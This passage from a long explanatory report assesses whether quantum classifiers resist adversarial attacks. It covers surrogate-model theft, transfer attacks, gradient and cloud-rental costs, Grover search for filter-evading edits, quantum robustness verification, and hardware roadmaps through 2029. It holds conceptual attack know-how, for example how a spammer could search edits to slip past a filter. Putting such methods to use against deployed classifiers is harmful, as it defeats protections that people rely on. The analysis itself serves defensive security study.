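where the functions T are easy to compute and their number m is manageable. The trained gates determine the coefficients C, and calculating these from the angles may be too hard for an ordinary computer. But an attacker who can query the classifier at enough well-chosen inputs can find them by solving linear equations. Masot-Llima and colleagues prove that an ordinary computer can also fit a sum of this form to the training data efficiently, while training the quantum circuit itself can be hard even for a quantum computer.

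A defender's best hope is Class 3, where the circuits are deep, contain many non-Clifford gates and have no structure that a known method can exploit. Some models in this class have a proven learning advantage under standard assumptions, including one built on the discrete logarithm, a problem also used in encryption. But a model belongs in Class 3 only if no known method describes it, and someone may find one later. The classification is also based mostly on the worst case, and the functions that training actually produces may be much simpler. It is also a poor guide to amplitude encoding, because it measures how the required computation grows with the number of qubits. The matrix A grows exponentially with the number of qubits but only as the square of the number of pixels.

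A classical model can match a quantum model's performance on a task without being a good copy of it. Rodriguez-Grasa, Jerbi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Surrogate Based Dequantization of Quantum Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between simulating a quantum algorithm and training a related classical model that performs about as well. Two models can be equally accurate on ordinary photographs and still disagree on altered ones, so training a classical model to similar accuracy doesn't give an attacker her surrogate. It does weaken the case for using the quantum model, since robustness might then be the only reason left to choose it.

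### Do the 2026 learning results help the defender?

Two results from 2026 give the strongest evidence that quantum computers can learn things that ordinary computers can't learn with reasonable resources. Both concern accuracy and resource use, and neither shows that a quantum classifier is harder to fool.

In April 2026, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues proved in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that a small quantum computer can learn certain classification tasks that would require exponentially more memory on an ordinary machine. The quantum computer receives the data one sample at a time, uses each sample to slightly adjust its state, and then discards the sample. The number of qubits grows only as a power of log D, where D is the number of features. An ordinary machine whose memory grows as D^0.99 can't do every task of this kind from a comparable number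 of samples. The proof assumes nothing about which problems are hard to compute.

They also simulated the method on film reviews and gene-activity data from single cells. It needed fewer than 60 logical qubits, which are error-corrected qubits built from many physical ones. Ordinary methods needed between ten thousand and a million times as much memory for the same accuracy, counting one stored number as one logical qubit.

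But the quantum computer learns the same rule as a standard method, the least-squares support vector machine, which gives an input x the label

sign(w · x)

An ordinary computer with enough memory to store the data would learn the same rule and be just as easy to fool. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such a computer could keep up and might even be faster. The protection would therefore work only against attackers without that much memory.

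The method also produces a compact classical model, so that an ordinary computer can label new inputs. Anyone who stole the file could use it as easily as the owner, and could test any number of altered reviews without the owner noticing. The thief could also score words one at a time to find the most influential ones, then add them to a review. Zhao and colleagues also prove an advantage for data that change over time, but the underlying rule in that case stays roughly the same, so a stolen model would stay useful.

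Danaci, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits*, consider inputs that are already quantum states. Each state hides a function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. The task is to output a string y together with the bit

b = f(y) ⊕ f(y ⊕ α)

where ⊕ adds bits without carrying, and α is a fixed string that the learner has to discover from examples. A quantum computer can learn α and then process each new state with a circuit suited to it. The alternative is to measure every state in a way fixed in advance and leave the rest to an ordinary computer.

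At 30 to 40 noisy qubits, the fixed measurements would often take months or years to match the quantum computer's accuracy. In one case with 30 qubits and 10% noise in the input states, they would take at least a year at a million measurements a second. Danaci and colleagues simulated the noisy quantum circuit only up to 22 qubits and extrapolated beyond that, and they describe the task as contrived. Their simulated noise is also random, whereas an attacker would choose the most damaging change.

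This model is in one sense even easier to steal than the one from April, because α is only 30 or 40 bits long. A thief who received unknown quantum states would still need a quantum computer to use it. But an attacker who designed the input would know f, and could work out b from α with two evaluations of f. An attacker who submits a photograph likewise has a complete description of the input. The advantage in this experiment comes from how hard it is to extract information from an unknown quantum state, so it doesn't carry over to a classifier for photographs.

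### The defender's dilemma

The structure that lets a defender train a quantum circuit reliably may also let an attacker simulate it or fit a surrogate, but without that structure the defender may be unable to train the classifier. A compact classical version of the classifier takes little compute to run but is easy to copy. If the defender keeps the classifier on quantum hardware instead, every answer still reveals information about it.

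This dilemma has exceptions. Class 3 models with a proven advantage show that a circuit can be trainable in principle without being simulable by any known method, although the known examples rely on special mathematical structure that photographs are unlikely to have. "Efficient" simulation can also be too slow in practice. If the number of steps grows as the tenth power of the number of qubits, simulating a 100-qubit classifier takes 10²⁰ steps. At a trillion steps a second, the attacker would wait three years for each answer. A better algorithm or a larger computer could remove that obstacle.

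The defender can also keep the circuit secret, limit queries and return only labels. Each measure makes copying harder, but all three would also protect an ordinary network, so they count as a quantum advantage only if they work better for quantum classifiers.

The looseness also helps attackers, who can succeed with an imperfect copy. For example, the Fourier network of Wendlinger and colleagues produced successful attacks without being fitted to the quantum classifier's answers. So a proof that nobody can simulate a circuit efficiently would not show that the circuit is safe from attack.

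To escape the dilemma, a defender would need a classifier for ordinary data that trains well, has no known efficient classical description, and stays accurate against attacks built using surrogates fitted to its answers. With angle encoding, it would probably need at least 50 qubits. With amplitude encoding, a single copy of the image wouldn't be enough at any circuit depth. An attacker can find A from the scores when images are small, and if she obtains the circuit, she can simulate it when they are large.

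## What does an attacker gain from a quantum computer?

A quantum computer would help an attacker most against a quantum classifier that is too large to simulate on a classical computer, because the attacker could train a similar classifier and use it to compute attacks. Nobody has yet shown that attacks computed on a quantum computer work better against ordinary neural networks than those computed on a laptop. Quantum computers can also speed up blind search, but attackers rarely need to search blindly. Defenders could use the same speed-up to look for flaws.

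Research on attacking ordinary models with quantum computers has barely begun. In *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning: From Classical Adaptations to Quantum-Native Methods*, Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues (2026) call it post-quantum adversarial machine learning, date it to 2024, and leave it out of their survey because there is so little work to review. The Melbourne benchmark included attacks of this kind in 2022, but they were computed on simulators.

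### A surrogate of the same kind

Attacks transfer more easily between similar models because those models tend to rely on the same features. West and colleagues think their 200-layer and 500-layer quantum classifiers independently learned similar fragile features, though to a lesser extent than ordinary networks do.

The weighted sums used earlier show how much similarity an attacker needs. Suppose the target multiplies each of 784 pixels by +0.05 or −0.05, and its output has to shift by 3 before the label changes. The attacker changes every pixel by ε in the direction her surrogate indicates, and the surrogate is right about the direction for a share p of the pixels. The other pixels push the output back, so the total shift is

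784 × 0.05 × ε × (2p − 1)

The surrogate has to be right about 88% of the pixels at ε = 0.1, but only 69% at ε = 0.2. An attacker can therefore compensate for a mediocre surrogate by making larger changes, until they become too obvious.

Owning a quantum computer doesn't guarantee an attacker a good surrogate. In the experiments of Wendlinger and colleagues, attacks computed on a quantum classifier with angle encoding failed against one with amplitude encoding. The attacker would do best to copy the defender's encoding and circuit design and train on similar data, but she would have to find out or guess all three. She needs quantum hardware for this only if the circuit is too large to simulate, and the circuits in the transfer experiments described so far were small enough to simulate.

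### What a gradient costs on quantum hardware

For a circuit that large, the attacker has to train her surrogate on the quantum computer itself. The usual way to get gradients is the parameter-shift rule from the one-qubit example, which requires two circuits for each trained angle. Ren and colleagues trained their superconducting classifiers this way in *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits* (2022).

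The 200-layer classifier in the Melbourne benchmark has 39 gates per layer, 30 of which are rotations with a trained angle. That makes 6,000 angles, so computing one gradient takes 12,000 circuits, two per angle. At 1,000 runs per circuit, each training image needs 12 million runs, and one pass through the 60,000 training images of MNIST needs 720 billion. This would take more than eight days at a million runs a second, which is very optimistic for a circuit with thousands of gates, and almost 23 years at 1,000 runs a second.

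Computing an attack on the trained surrogate takes far fewer circuit runs than training it. The attacker needs the slope for each pixel instead of each trained angle. With amplitude encoding, changing one pixel rotates the encoded state within a plane, so the output follows the same kind of wave as cos 2x, and two circuits again give the slope. A 784-pixel image therefore takes 1,568 circuits per step. Ten steps of projected gradient descent take about 16 million runs, little more than one training gradient requires.

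Small slopes need more runs than this, but she can tolerate a lot of error because the attack uses only the sign of each slope. For a slope of 0.01, she needs far fewer than the 80,000 runs per setting calculated earlier. If her surrogate is otherwise accurate, about 28,000 runs are enough when she needs the right sign for 88% of the pixels, and about 5,000 when she needs it for 69%. Measurement noise is therefore a weaker obstacle than the number of runs needed for a precise gradient suggests.

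The attacker also has to train only once, after which she can attack as many images as she likes. The defender needs similar resources to train the original classifier, so the need for training mainly keeps out attackers with fewer resources than the defender.

Some attacks do require control over quantum equipment. Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise phases of a quantum system. To attack it, they prepared qubits in a simple starting state, disturbed each one slightly, and then let the system evolve as usual. The classifier had labelled all the undisturbed states correctly but, according to a review by West and colleagues, only 25% of the disturbed ones. An attacker with a laptop might be able to calculate these disturbances but couldn't apply them to the qubits, which she wouldn't need to do to attack a classifier of photographs.

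### Are quantum-made attacks on ordinary networks stronger?

In the Melbourne benchmark, attacks computed on quantum classifiers fooled ordinary networks by changing meaningful features, such as the sleeves of a T-shirt. In their 2023 review, West and colleagues call these attacks very strong, but note that an attacker can also get meaningful perturbations by attacking an ordinary network that has learned robust features, for example through adversarial training. The attacker can train this surrogate network on an ordinary computer. West and colleagues leave open whether quantum attacks in general will resemble attacks on robust networks or on undefended ones.

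A fair test would compare attacks of the same strength computed on an undefended network, an adversarially trained network and a quantum classifier by trying each set on several other networks. No study described here does this in full. The benchmark made part of the comparison and showed no sign of a quantum advantage. Attacks computed on one undefended network already fooled another, and adversarially trained networks withstood the attacks computed on the quantum classifier.

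Changing meaningful features also makes an attack easier to notice. If the change alters the correct label, the picture is no longer an adversarial example in the usual sense.

### Grover's algorithm

An attacker could also use a quantum computer to search through possible changes. Suppose a spammer has 40 optional edits to a message, such as swapping a word for a synonym, and only one combination gets past the filter. Trying the combinations one by one could take 2⁴⁰ trials, or about 1.1 trillion.

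Grover's algorithm starts with a quantum state that gives every combination the same amplitude. Each round flips the sign of the amplitude of the combination that works, then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which makes that one slightly larger. As PostQuantum's *Quantum Computing for Cybersecurity Professionals* explains, with N combinations each round rotates the state by an angle of about 2/√N, and reaching the answer takes a quarter turn, π/2. The number of rounds is therefore about

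(π/2) / (2/√N) ≈ 0.79√N

For 2⁴⁰ combinations, Grover's algorithm needs roughly 820,000 rounds, each of which calls the filter as part of the quantum computation. No quantum algorithm can do better if the search has no structure to exploit. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in 1997 that about √N calls are necessary, and Zalka showed in 1999 that Grover's algorithm is exactly optimal.

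This matters little for most attacks on images, because following the gradient works far better than blind search. If an attacker moves each of 784 pixels either up or down by ε, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible patterns, or about 10²³⁶. If only one of them worked, Grover's algorithm would need around 10¹¹⁸ rounds to find it. Many patterns usually work, which makes any search easier, but the fast gradient sign method finds a promising one by computing a single gradient. The repeated attacks described earlier needed only five or ten steps.

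Grover's algorithm is more promising when the target gives no useful gradient. Examples include a filter built from fixed rules and a network whose neurons output only +1 or −1, where a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output exactly the same. *Quantum-Enhanced Weight Optimization for Neural Networks Using Grover's Algorithm* (2025) uses Grover search to train an ordinary network, finding weights that lower the loss without calculating gradients. An attacker could in principle search for inputs that raise the loss instead.

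Even then, the spammer would need the target's code or a good surrogate. Grover's algorithm has to run the model on a combination of many inputs at once, so it doesn't work on a remote filter that accepts one ordinary message at a time. Classical attackers also have better options than trying every combination of edits. If the filter returns a score, the spammer can test the 40 edits separately and keep the ones that help. She can also train a smooth surrogate that does have a gradient.

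Speed is another problem, because Grover's rounds have to run one after another. An ordinary processor that tests a million combinations a second gets through all 2⁴⁰ in 13 days, and a thousand such processors take 18 minutes. To finish in 18 minutes, a quantum computer would have to complete each round, including the whole filter, in 1.3 milliseconds. Dividing the work among a thousand quantum computers would make it only about 32 times faster, the square root of a thousand. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends the speed-up as real in *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)*. He also says that researchers have long understood how unfavourable constants can cancel an algorithm's theoretical advantage, and how much overhead error correction adds.

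### Using the same search to verify a network

Robustness verification checks whether any change to an input within ε would alter the network's label. Such a change is an adversarial example, and a proof that none exists is a certificate. Faster search would therefore help defenders as well as attackers. With the same number of calls to the network as a classical search, Grover's algorithm could cover a search space described by twice as many bits. The defender still has the harder task, because they must rule out every possible change, while the attacker needs to find only one that works.

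In *Quantum Robustness Verification* (2022), Franco, Wollschläger and colleagues describe their work as the first to certify neural networks with quantum computers. They used ReLU networks, in which each neuron either passes on its signal or outputs zero. If we fix which neurons are on, the network becomes linear, and standard methods can quickly find the worst permitted input. Checking every on-off pattern is difficult because even their test networks, with 40 neurons in two hidden layers, could have up to 2⁴⁰ of them.

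Franco and colleagues split the work between a quantum computer and an ordinary one. The quantum computer proposes a pattern. The ordinary computer solves the linear problem for that pattern and returns a constraint that helps rule out others. The two computers repeat these steps until their estimates of the worst case meet. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, the input is safe.

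They ran the quantum part on a D-Wave annealer, a machine that looks for the lowest-energy arrangement of many interacting qubits. Each arrangement stands for a string of 0s and 1s, and the team set the interactions so that better strings have lower energy. A result counted as correct if the estimate was no higher than the true worst case, since an estimate that is too high could certify an unsafe input. For an adversarially trained network on 100 MNIST images, the share of correct results was:

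| Attack strength ε | Simulated annealing on an ordinary computer | D-Wave quantum annealer |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 96% | 73% |
| 2/255 | 91% | 50% |
| 4/255 | 67% | 34% |
| 8/255 | 17% | 11% |

The paper attributes the decline to its limit of 15 rounds, which was set to keep the comparison fair. The procedure did not converge on a 65-qubit IBM machine, which was tested with only one image. A hybrid service from D-Wave, which does part of the work on ordinary processors, came close to the exact answer within six rounds for all ten images tested.

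An exact solver on an ordinary server averaged 0.14 seconds or less on the same kind of problem. It can handle up to 2⁴⁰ patterns this quickly because it uses the network's structure to rule out most of them without checking them. Grover's algorithm searches without using that structure, so to match that time it would have to complete each of its 820,000 rounds in under 0.2 microseconds. Franco and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept and expect a polynomial speed-up at best, with running times that still grow exponentially.

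Later work has made the problem smaller without showing that quantum hardware solves it faster. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) targets Ising machines, which include quantum annealers and optical devices. Most of the team work for a quantum hardware company. If a neuron's response has 32 segments, the usual method uses 32 binary variables to record which one applies, whereas theirs numbers the segments in binary and needs only five. This halved the number of variables on an MNIST network with two hidden layers. They also report that better constraints gave a speed-up of up to 13 times, but they measured it against standard versions of their own approach rather than the best classical verifiers.

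Li and colleagues also prove that for shallow networks with a fixed number of inputs, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. With d inputs and one hidden layer of P neurons, it grows at most as P^(2d+1). That is P⁷ for three sensor readings but P¹⁵⁶⁹ for a 784-pixel image, so the guarantee has no practical value for images.

Binary neural networks, whose weights and signals take only two values, suit these machines better because they are already written in bits. An attack on one flips some of the input bits, and ε is the number of flips allowed. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to flip exactly five of 784 bits. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) rewrites the search for a successful set of flips in a form that quantum annealers accept, but its tests used small networks on classical machines. *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising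 Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the same problem with digital chips that use no quantum effects. If such chips prove faster, neither attackers nor defenders will need a quantum computer for this search.

An annealer is also more useful for finding flaws than for ruling them out. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running it through the network, but an annealer that finds none may have missed one. A Grover search that repeatedly finds nothing is much better evidence that none exists, provided the hardware works. Defenders might also benefit during training, before verification begins. *Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Robust Training* (2026) proposes an algorithm for training robust models.

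### The risks of renting a quantum computer

Many users rent quantum computers through cloud services such as IBM Quantum, Amazon Braket and Microsoft Azure Quantum. Nowmi and colleagues warn that sharing a machine exposes a classifier to new kinds of attack. One customer's operations can disturb another's qubits, an effect called crosstalk, and signals such as timing or power use can leak information about what a circuit does. The provider's staff and software may also handle the circuit before it runs. An attacker doesn't need to own a quantum computer for these attacks, and some may require only an account on the same service.

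Razavi-Far and colleagues divide the points of attack into the input, the circuit, the measurement and the hardware. An attacker with access to the circuit could hide malicious operations in it or learn the defender's secret design. An attacker who stole a circuit too large to simulate, along with its angles, could run it on rented quantum hardware and compute white-box attacks there.

Not all of these attacks work well yet. Nowmi and colleagues tested a circuit-level backdoor, a hidden modification meant to make the classifier misbehave on command, and it failed when the classifier had many labels. But Dowling and colleagues' protection against universal attacks assumes that the attacker can't interfere with the qubits. It may not hold on shared hardware if another customer can disturb the machine while the classifier is running.

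## How large a quantum computer is needed, and who can use one?

The quantum classifiers that researchers have tested so far are small compared with the machines that companies plan to build. QVC200, the 200-layer classifier in the Melbourne benchmark, would need ten reliable qubits, and several companies intend to have machines with hundreds of reliable qubits by 2029. At least one of these machines will be available to rent from the start, so attackers will soon be able to use the same kind of machine as a defender whose classifier fits on it.

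### The 2023 estimate

In their 2023 review, West and colleagues made a rough estimate of what it would take to run QVC200 with full error correction. The circuit has about 10,000 gates. Each of its ten qubits would be a logical qubit in a surface code, which lays out physical qubits in a grid and repeatedly measures some of them to find errors. The code's distance, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information without anyone noticing. A logical qubit needs about d² physical qubits to hold the information and about as many again to do the checking, so at distance 20 the classifier needs

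10 × 2d² = 10 × 2 × 20² = 8,000 physical qubits

West and colleagues thought distance 20 might be possible on the machines with more than 4,000 qubits that IBM expected to have in 2025, and distance 30 on machines with more than 10,000, expected after 2026. The calculation above gives 8,000 qubits for distance 20 and 18,000 for distance 30. Their figures are much closer to the 4,000 and 9,000 needed at d² qubits per logical qubit, so the researchers may have left out the checking qubits. They describe their estimate as only qualitative.

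The gate count also grows. An error-corrected machine usually can't rotate a qubit through an arbitrary angle directly, so it approximates the rotation with a sequence of simpler gates, including the T gate, the standard non-Clifford gate. Every T gate uses up a specially prepared "magic state", which takes many operations to purify. West and colleagues allow a factor of 100 to 1,000 for this overhead, which turns 10,000 gates into 1 million to 10 million operations.

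To a first approximation, the number of gates that a surface code can run before an error gets through grows as

(p/p₀)^(−d/2)

where p is the error rate of the physical gates and p₀ is the threshold, about 0.5%, below which adding qubits helps. West and colleagues conclude that distance 20 might be enough if p is about 0.15%. The expression then comes to about 170,000. It gives only the rate of growth, though, and multiplying by 30, a typical constant for surface codes, makes it about five million, within the range they need.

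### What IBM delivered

IBM's largest chip in 2025 was still Condor, which came out in December 2023 with 1,121 qubits, according to Monitor's *Kvantni napredek v IBM-u*. IBM did not build a 4,000-qubit machine in 2025. Condor's error rate was five times that of an older 127-qubit chip, and IBM's next chips were much smaller. The two from 2025 were Nighthawk, with 120 qubits, and Loon, a 112-qubit test chip for error correction, according to Live Science's *IBM unveils two new quantum processors*.

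A year later, the latest Nighthawk still has 120 qubits. In November 2026, IBM (2026) announced a successor with 520 usable qubits and a plan to join two of these in 2027, which would give 1,040. That is about a tenth of the number West and colleagues were counting on for distance 30.

Error rates came closer to the estimate by West and colleagues, which called for 0.15%. By late 2025, more than half of the qubit pairs tested on IBM's Heron machines had error rates below 0.1% per two-qubit gate, according to Tom's Hardware's *IBM unveils new 'Quantum Nighthawk' 120-qubit processor and software stack*. Anyone planning around these roadmaps should probably treat qubit counts and error rates as separate forecasts, since IBM missed badly on qubit counts but did well on error rates.

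### The leading machines in late 2026

The best published error correction comes from Quantinuum's Helios, which holds 98 barium ions in electromagnetic traps. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used Helios to store a logical qubit in a colour code, an alternative to the surface code. At distances 3, 5 and 7 they measured about 550, 38 and 5 errors per million rounds of checking. The last figure comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, so it could easily be off by half.

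That distance-7 logical qubit takes up 73 of the 98 ions. Quantinuum's announcement (2026) gives "up to 37" physical qubits per logical qubit, but that figure excludes the qubits that check for errors. For calculation rather than storage, Lavasani and colleagues used distance 5, where an operation on two logical qubits failed about 70 times per million. Distance 7 would have needed more qubits than Helios has. They have not yet shown magic states of similar quality in this code, and the machine needs those to run T gates reliably.

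A more compact code gives more logical qubits but with more errors. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) encoded two logical qubits in 20 ions, plus others for checking, on the same machine. Operations on the pair failed about 280 times per million, compared with 1,200 for unprotected qubits. A stored logical qubit on Google's 105-qubit Willow chip had 772 errors per million rounds, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

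Headlines often report far more logical qubits. In July 2026 IBM (2026) announced a calculation with 70, using 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates. But *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) explains that the code in that experiment only detects errors, and the team threw away the runs in which it found one. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that Infleqtion's 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms also rely on detection. Detection works for short circuits, but as a circuit gets longer, fewer runs survive, until almost none are left.

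| Machine | Logical qubits | Treatment of errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helios, colour code, distance 7 | 1 | Corrected | 5 errors per million rounds |
| Helios, colour code, distance 5 | 2 | Corrected | 70 errors per million two-qubit operations |
| Helios, compact code | 2 | Corrected | 280 errors per million two-qubit operations |
| Google Willow | 1 | Corrected | 772 errors per million rounds |
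| IBM, July 2026 | 70 | Detected, bad runs discarded | Fidelity of at least 0.349 in the runs kept |

IBM's experiment also shows how quickly a claim that a circuit is beyond simulation can weaken. The company declared the field "firmly in the quantum advantage era". Its first circuit of this kind had 70 qubits arranged in a line, and *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) reports that researchers soon calculated the exact probabilities of all its samples on ordinary computers. The circuit's 468 T gates made it infeasible to simulate with the stabilizer methods described earlier, but the line arrangement allowed a different method to work with little computation. A defender who relies on her classifier being too hard to simulate risks someone finding such a method.

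### A smaller estimate for the same classifier

The Helios results suggest that QVC200 might need far fewer than 8,000 physical qubits. Each step up in code distance reduced gate errors by a factor of about nine. If that continued, distance 11 would bring the 70 errors per million operations down to about 0.1, and a run of a million operations would finish without an error nine times out of ten. A colour code of distance d uses (3d² − 1)/2 physical qubits per logical qubit, including those used for checking. That is 181 at distance 11, so ten logical qubits would take 1,810.

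This is a long extrapolation from two distances, and the true factor could be from about 5 to 17. It also leaves out the ions needed to make magic states. T gates may well be a bigger obstacle than qubits. A rotation accurate to one part in 100,000 takes about 50 T gates, so QVC200's 6,000 trained rotations would take about 300,000, compared with the 468 in IBM's experiment. According to The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026), the US Energy Department wants a machine with 100 logical qubits and 100,000 "hard operations" by late 2028. If those operations are T gates, the machine would have ten times as many qubits as the classifier needs but could run only a third of the T gates it needs.

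A defender might also manage without error correction. QVC200 has nine entangling gates in each layer, or 1,800 in all. At an error rate of 0.1% per gate, about 17% of runs would finish without an error. If the other runs gave purely random answers, every measured average would shrink to about a sixth of its true size, and the defender could compensate by doing about 37 times as many runs. Real errors are harder to compensate for, because they can push the answer in a particular direction. The shorter circuit of Khatun and colleagues, which has 1,400 gates, would be easier to start with.

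### Getting the picture in

These counts leave out the steps needed to load the image, which roughly double with every added qubit under amplitude encoding. West and colleagues fit an MNIST image into nine qubits by putting two pixel values into each complex amplitude, but loading it still takes a circuit about 512 steps deep. Loading a million-pixel colour photograph exactly would take 22 qubits and around four million steps. IBM rates its current Nighthawk processor for about 7,500 operations.

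The group instead loads an approximate copy of the image. In its most systematic method, an ordinary computer first works backwards from the finished state. It finds a two-qubit gate that nearly disentangles the first qubit from the rest, moves to the next pair, and repeats the whole pass until the state is nearly all zeros. The quantum computer then starts from all zeros and applies the inverse of each gate in reverse order, which produces a state close to the image.

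They stopped refining the copy when its overlap F with the exact state reached 60%, because random noise in the pixels had hardly affected accuracy above that level. The resulting circuits needed about a hundredth as many entangling gates as circuits for exact loading. The group's small IBM test depended on this reduction to reach 95% accuracy. With exact loading, Nakhl and colleagues report 45.8%, no better than guessing.

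Nobody knows whether a 60% copy is good enough for a detailed photograph, where the label may depend on something small. Even if the hundredfold saving held at a million pixels, the image would take about 40,000 steps, several times more than Nighthawk can run. The ordinary computer also has to work out a new circuit for every image before the quantum computer can start. The method gives the defender no lasting secret, either. Nakhl and colleagues point out that the approximation isn't random, so an attacker could in principle compute her attack on the approximate images.

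Keeping entanglement low allows data to be loaded with fewer gates, but it also makes the resulting state easier to simulate classically with tensor networks. A deep circuit after the loading stage can add entanglement, but the defender then needs the resources to run it.

### Delay, and where the machine sits

The machine has to load the image again for every run. Nighthawk can take up to 100,000 samples a second, so at that rate a thousand runs of a short circuit would take about a hundredth of a second. Error correction makes each run much slower. Suppose a round of checking takes a microsecond, roughly the pace of superconducting machines, and each logical operation takes 20 rounds. Even with all ten logical qubits working at the same time, QVC200's one to ten million operations would take 2 to 20 seconds per run. At a thousand runs per image, the classifier would need between half an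 hour and five and a half hours to label one handwritten digit.

Running several machines in parallel would help, at several times the cost. Some delay may be tolerable for a fraud check or a malware scan, but not for steering a vehicle.

A vehicle can't carry a quantum computer either. IBM cools its equipment to below 15 millikelvin, and its latest two-module system took almost five days to reach operating temperature. Trapped-ion computers need vacuum chambers and banks of lasers. A drone or a security camera would therefore have to send its pictures to a data centre and wait for the answer, so an opponent who couldn't fool the classifier could try jamming the link. The drone could instead carry a compact copy of the classifier that runs on an ordinary computer, but an opponent could then capture the drone and the copy with it.

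### Who has one

American companies lead in most of these designs. IBM and Google build superconducting machines, Quantinuum (which also has a London site) and IonQ use trapped ions, and QuEra, Atom Computing and Infleqtion use neutral atoms. China's best-known processor, Zuchongzhi 3.0, has run hard sampling experiments on 83 superconducting qubits.

Russian researchers presented an ion computer equivalent to 72 qubits in December 2025, according to CNews' *Создан ионный квантовый компьютер с рекордно высоким уровнем точности* (2026). Its two-qubit operations are 96.5% accurate, compared with 99.92% for Helios, so the two machines are further apart than their qubit counts suggest. After 100 such operations, about 3% of runs on the Russian machine would be free of errors, and about 92% on Helios.

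Other countries buy machines or host them. QuEra's Gemini sits beside a supercomputer in Japan. Atom Computing and Microsoft are installing a machine called Magne for QuNorth, a Nordic initiative (Atom Computing, 2026). A government without a quantum industry can therefore have a machine on its own soil, though it would depend on a foreign supplier for repairs and upgrades.

### What an attacker can rent

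QuEra's 256-qubit Aquila has been for rent on Amazon Braket since 2022, but it is a special-purpose machine that can't run gate circuits such as QVC200. IBM's customers include the energy company E.ON and the software firm Q-CTRL. The bank JPMorgan Chase was an early user of Helios, according to Jacobs in *Quantinuum unveils Helios, claims a massive leap toward practical quantum computing*.

Rented quantum computers can already do things that are hard to simulate on classical ones. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) describes a 61-qubit experiment on IBM's latest Nighthawk processor, which the team ran through the ordinary cloud service with no special calibration. They estimate that Frontier, one of the largest supercomputers, would need about 110 years to produce samples of the same quality. But the fidelity was only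 about 0.2% at the circuit depth used for that comparison. A classifier with so little signal would need around 250,000 times as many runs as a noiseless one.

Prices vary by provider and contract, but IBM charged casual users about $100 a minute in 2025. At that price and 100,000 runs a second, the 16 million runs for a ten-step attack on one image would take under three minutes and cost about $270. Training the surrogate first would cost much more. For a classifier with as many angles as QVC200, one pass through 1,000 images would take 12 billion runs, or 33 hours and $200,000. A pass through all 60,000 MNIST images would cost $12 million. These are minimum costs, because deep circuits run more slowly than IBM's top speed.

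These sums matter only for a classifier too large to simulate. The cost of training would probably hold back a small criminal group more than access would. A state could afford it, but whether a hostile state could open an account depends on export rules and the provider's own checks.

The defender also has a running cost, while the attacker can rent a machine for a few days and stop. Checking a camera feed at 30 frames a second, with a thousand runs per frame, would take 30% of a Nighthawk's top speed day and night, or about $16 million a year at the same price.

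### How long a lead lasts

Defenders gain a lead from hardware only when their classifier is too large to simulate on a classical computer, and they keep it until attackers can get a quantum computer of the same size. By the extrapolation above, a classifier with 50 logical qubits at code distance 11 would need about 9,000 ions, a hundred times as many as Helios has. That machine would still be far smaller than one that could break encryption.

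Companies have announced machines with enough logical qubits for this:

| Planned machine | Year | Logical qubits | Stated performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuEra Libra | 2028 | Over 256 | About one million operations |
| IBM Starling | 2029 | 200 | 100 million operations |
| Quantinuum Apollo | 2029 | Hundreds | Full error correction |

QuEra (2026) plans to offer Libra through Amazon Braket from the year it arrives, so a defender who rents it would get access at about the same time as any attacker the service accepts. The figures for Starling come from Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra, el procesador cuántico*. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech called the Helios result impressive but said it remains to be seen whether error rates stay as low in more complex operations (The Vanguard USA, *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity*, 2026). All three dates could slip, as IBM's did,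 but a delay would postpone the defence along with the attack, so it wouldn't lengthen the lead.

Recent releases suggest that customers can get access to a new quantum computer soon after it is built. IBM introduced the current Nighthawk in September 2026, and by 11 November its clients and partners had run 34 billion circuits on it. Rival states have taken longer to catch up. Google ran its 53-qubit Sycamore experiment in 2019, and a Chinese team ran a larger one on Zuchongzhi 2.0 in 2021. A defender who built a machine privately and kept it off the cloud might hope for a lead of about two years over a state with its own programme, and a longer one over everyone else.

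She could try to extend it by choosing a classifier that only the largest machine can run. Simple angle encoding of an MNIST digit, for example, needs 784 qubits, more than the stated size of Libra or Starling. But she would have to wait years for that machine herself, and then pay to train and run a much larger circuit. No experiment has yet shown that such a circuit would resist attacks any better than a small one.

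## What does the quantum threat to encryption show about lasting advantage?

The best-documented security advantage from quantum computing is in codebreaking, where it favours the attacker. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody is known to have built one, but governments and companies have spent years replacing that encryption. Their progress gives some idea of how long a quantum advantage lasts when the other side has advance warning.

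### What Shor's algorithm breaks

Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over an open line. Each user publishes one key and keeps a related one private. In the RSA scheme, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find those primes can work out the private key. Lindsay (2020), in *Surviving the Quantum Cryptocalypse*, cites an estimate that a desktop computer would need more than six quadrillion years to find the primes for a 2048-bit key.

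In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors numbers by looking for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, we can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 respectively with 15.

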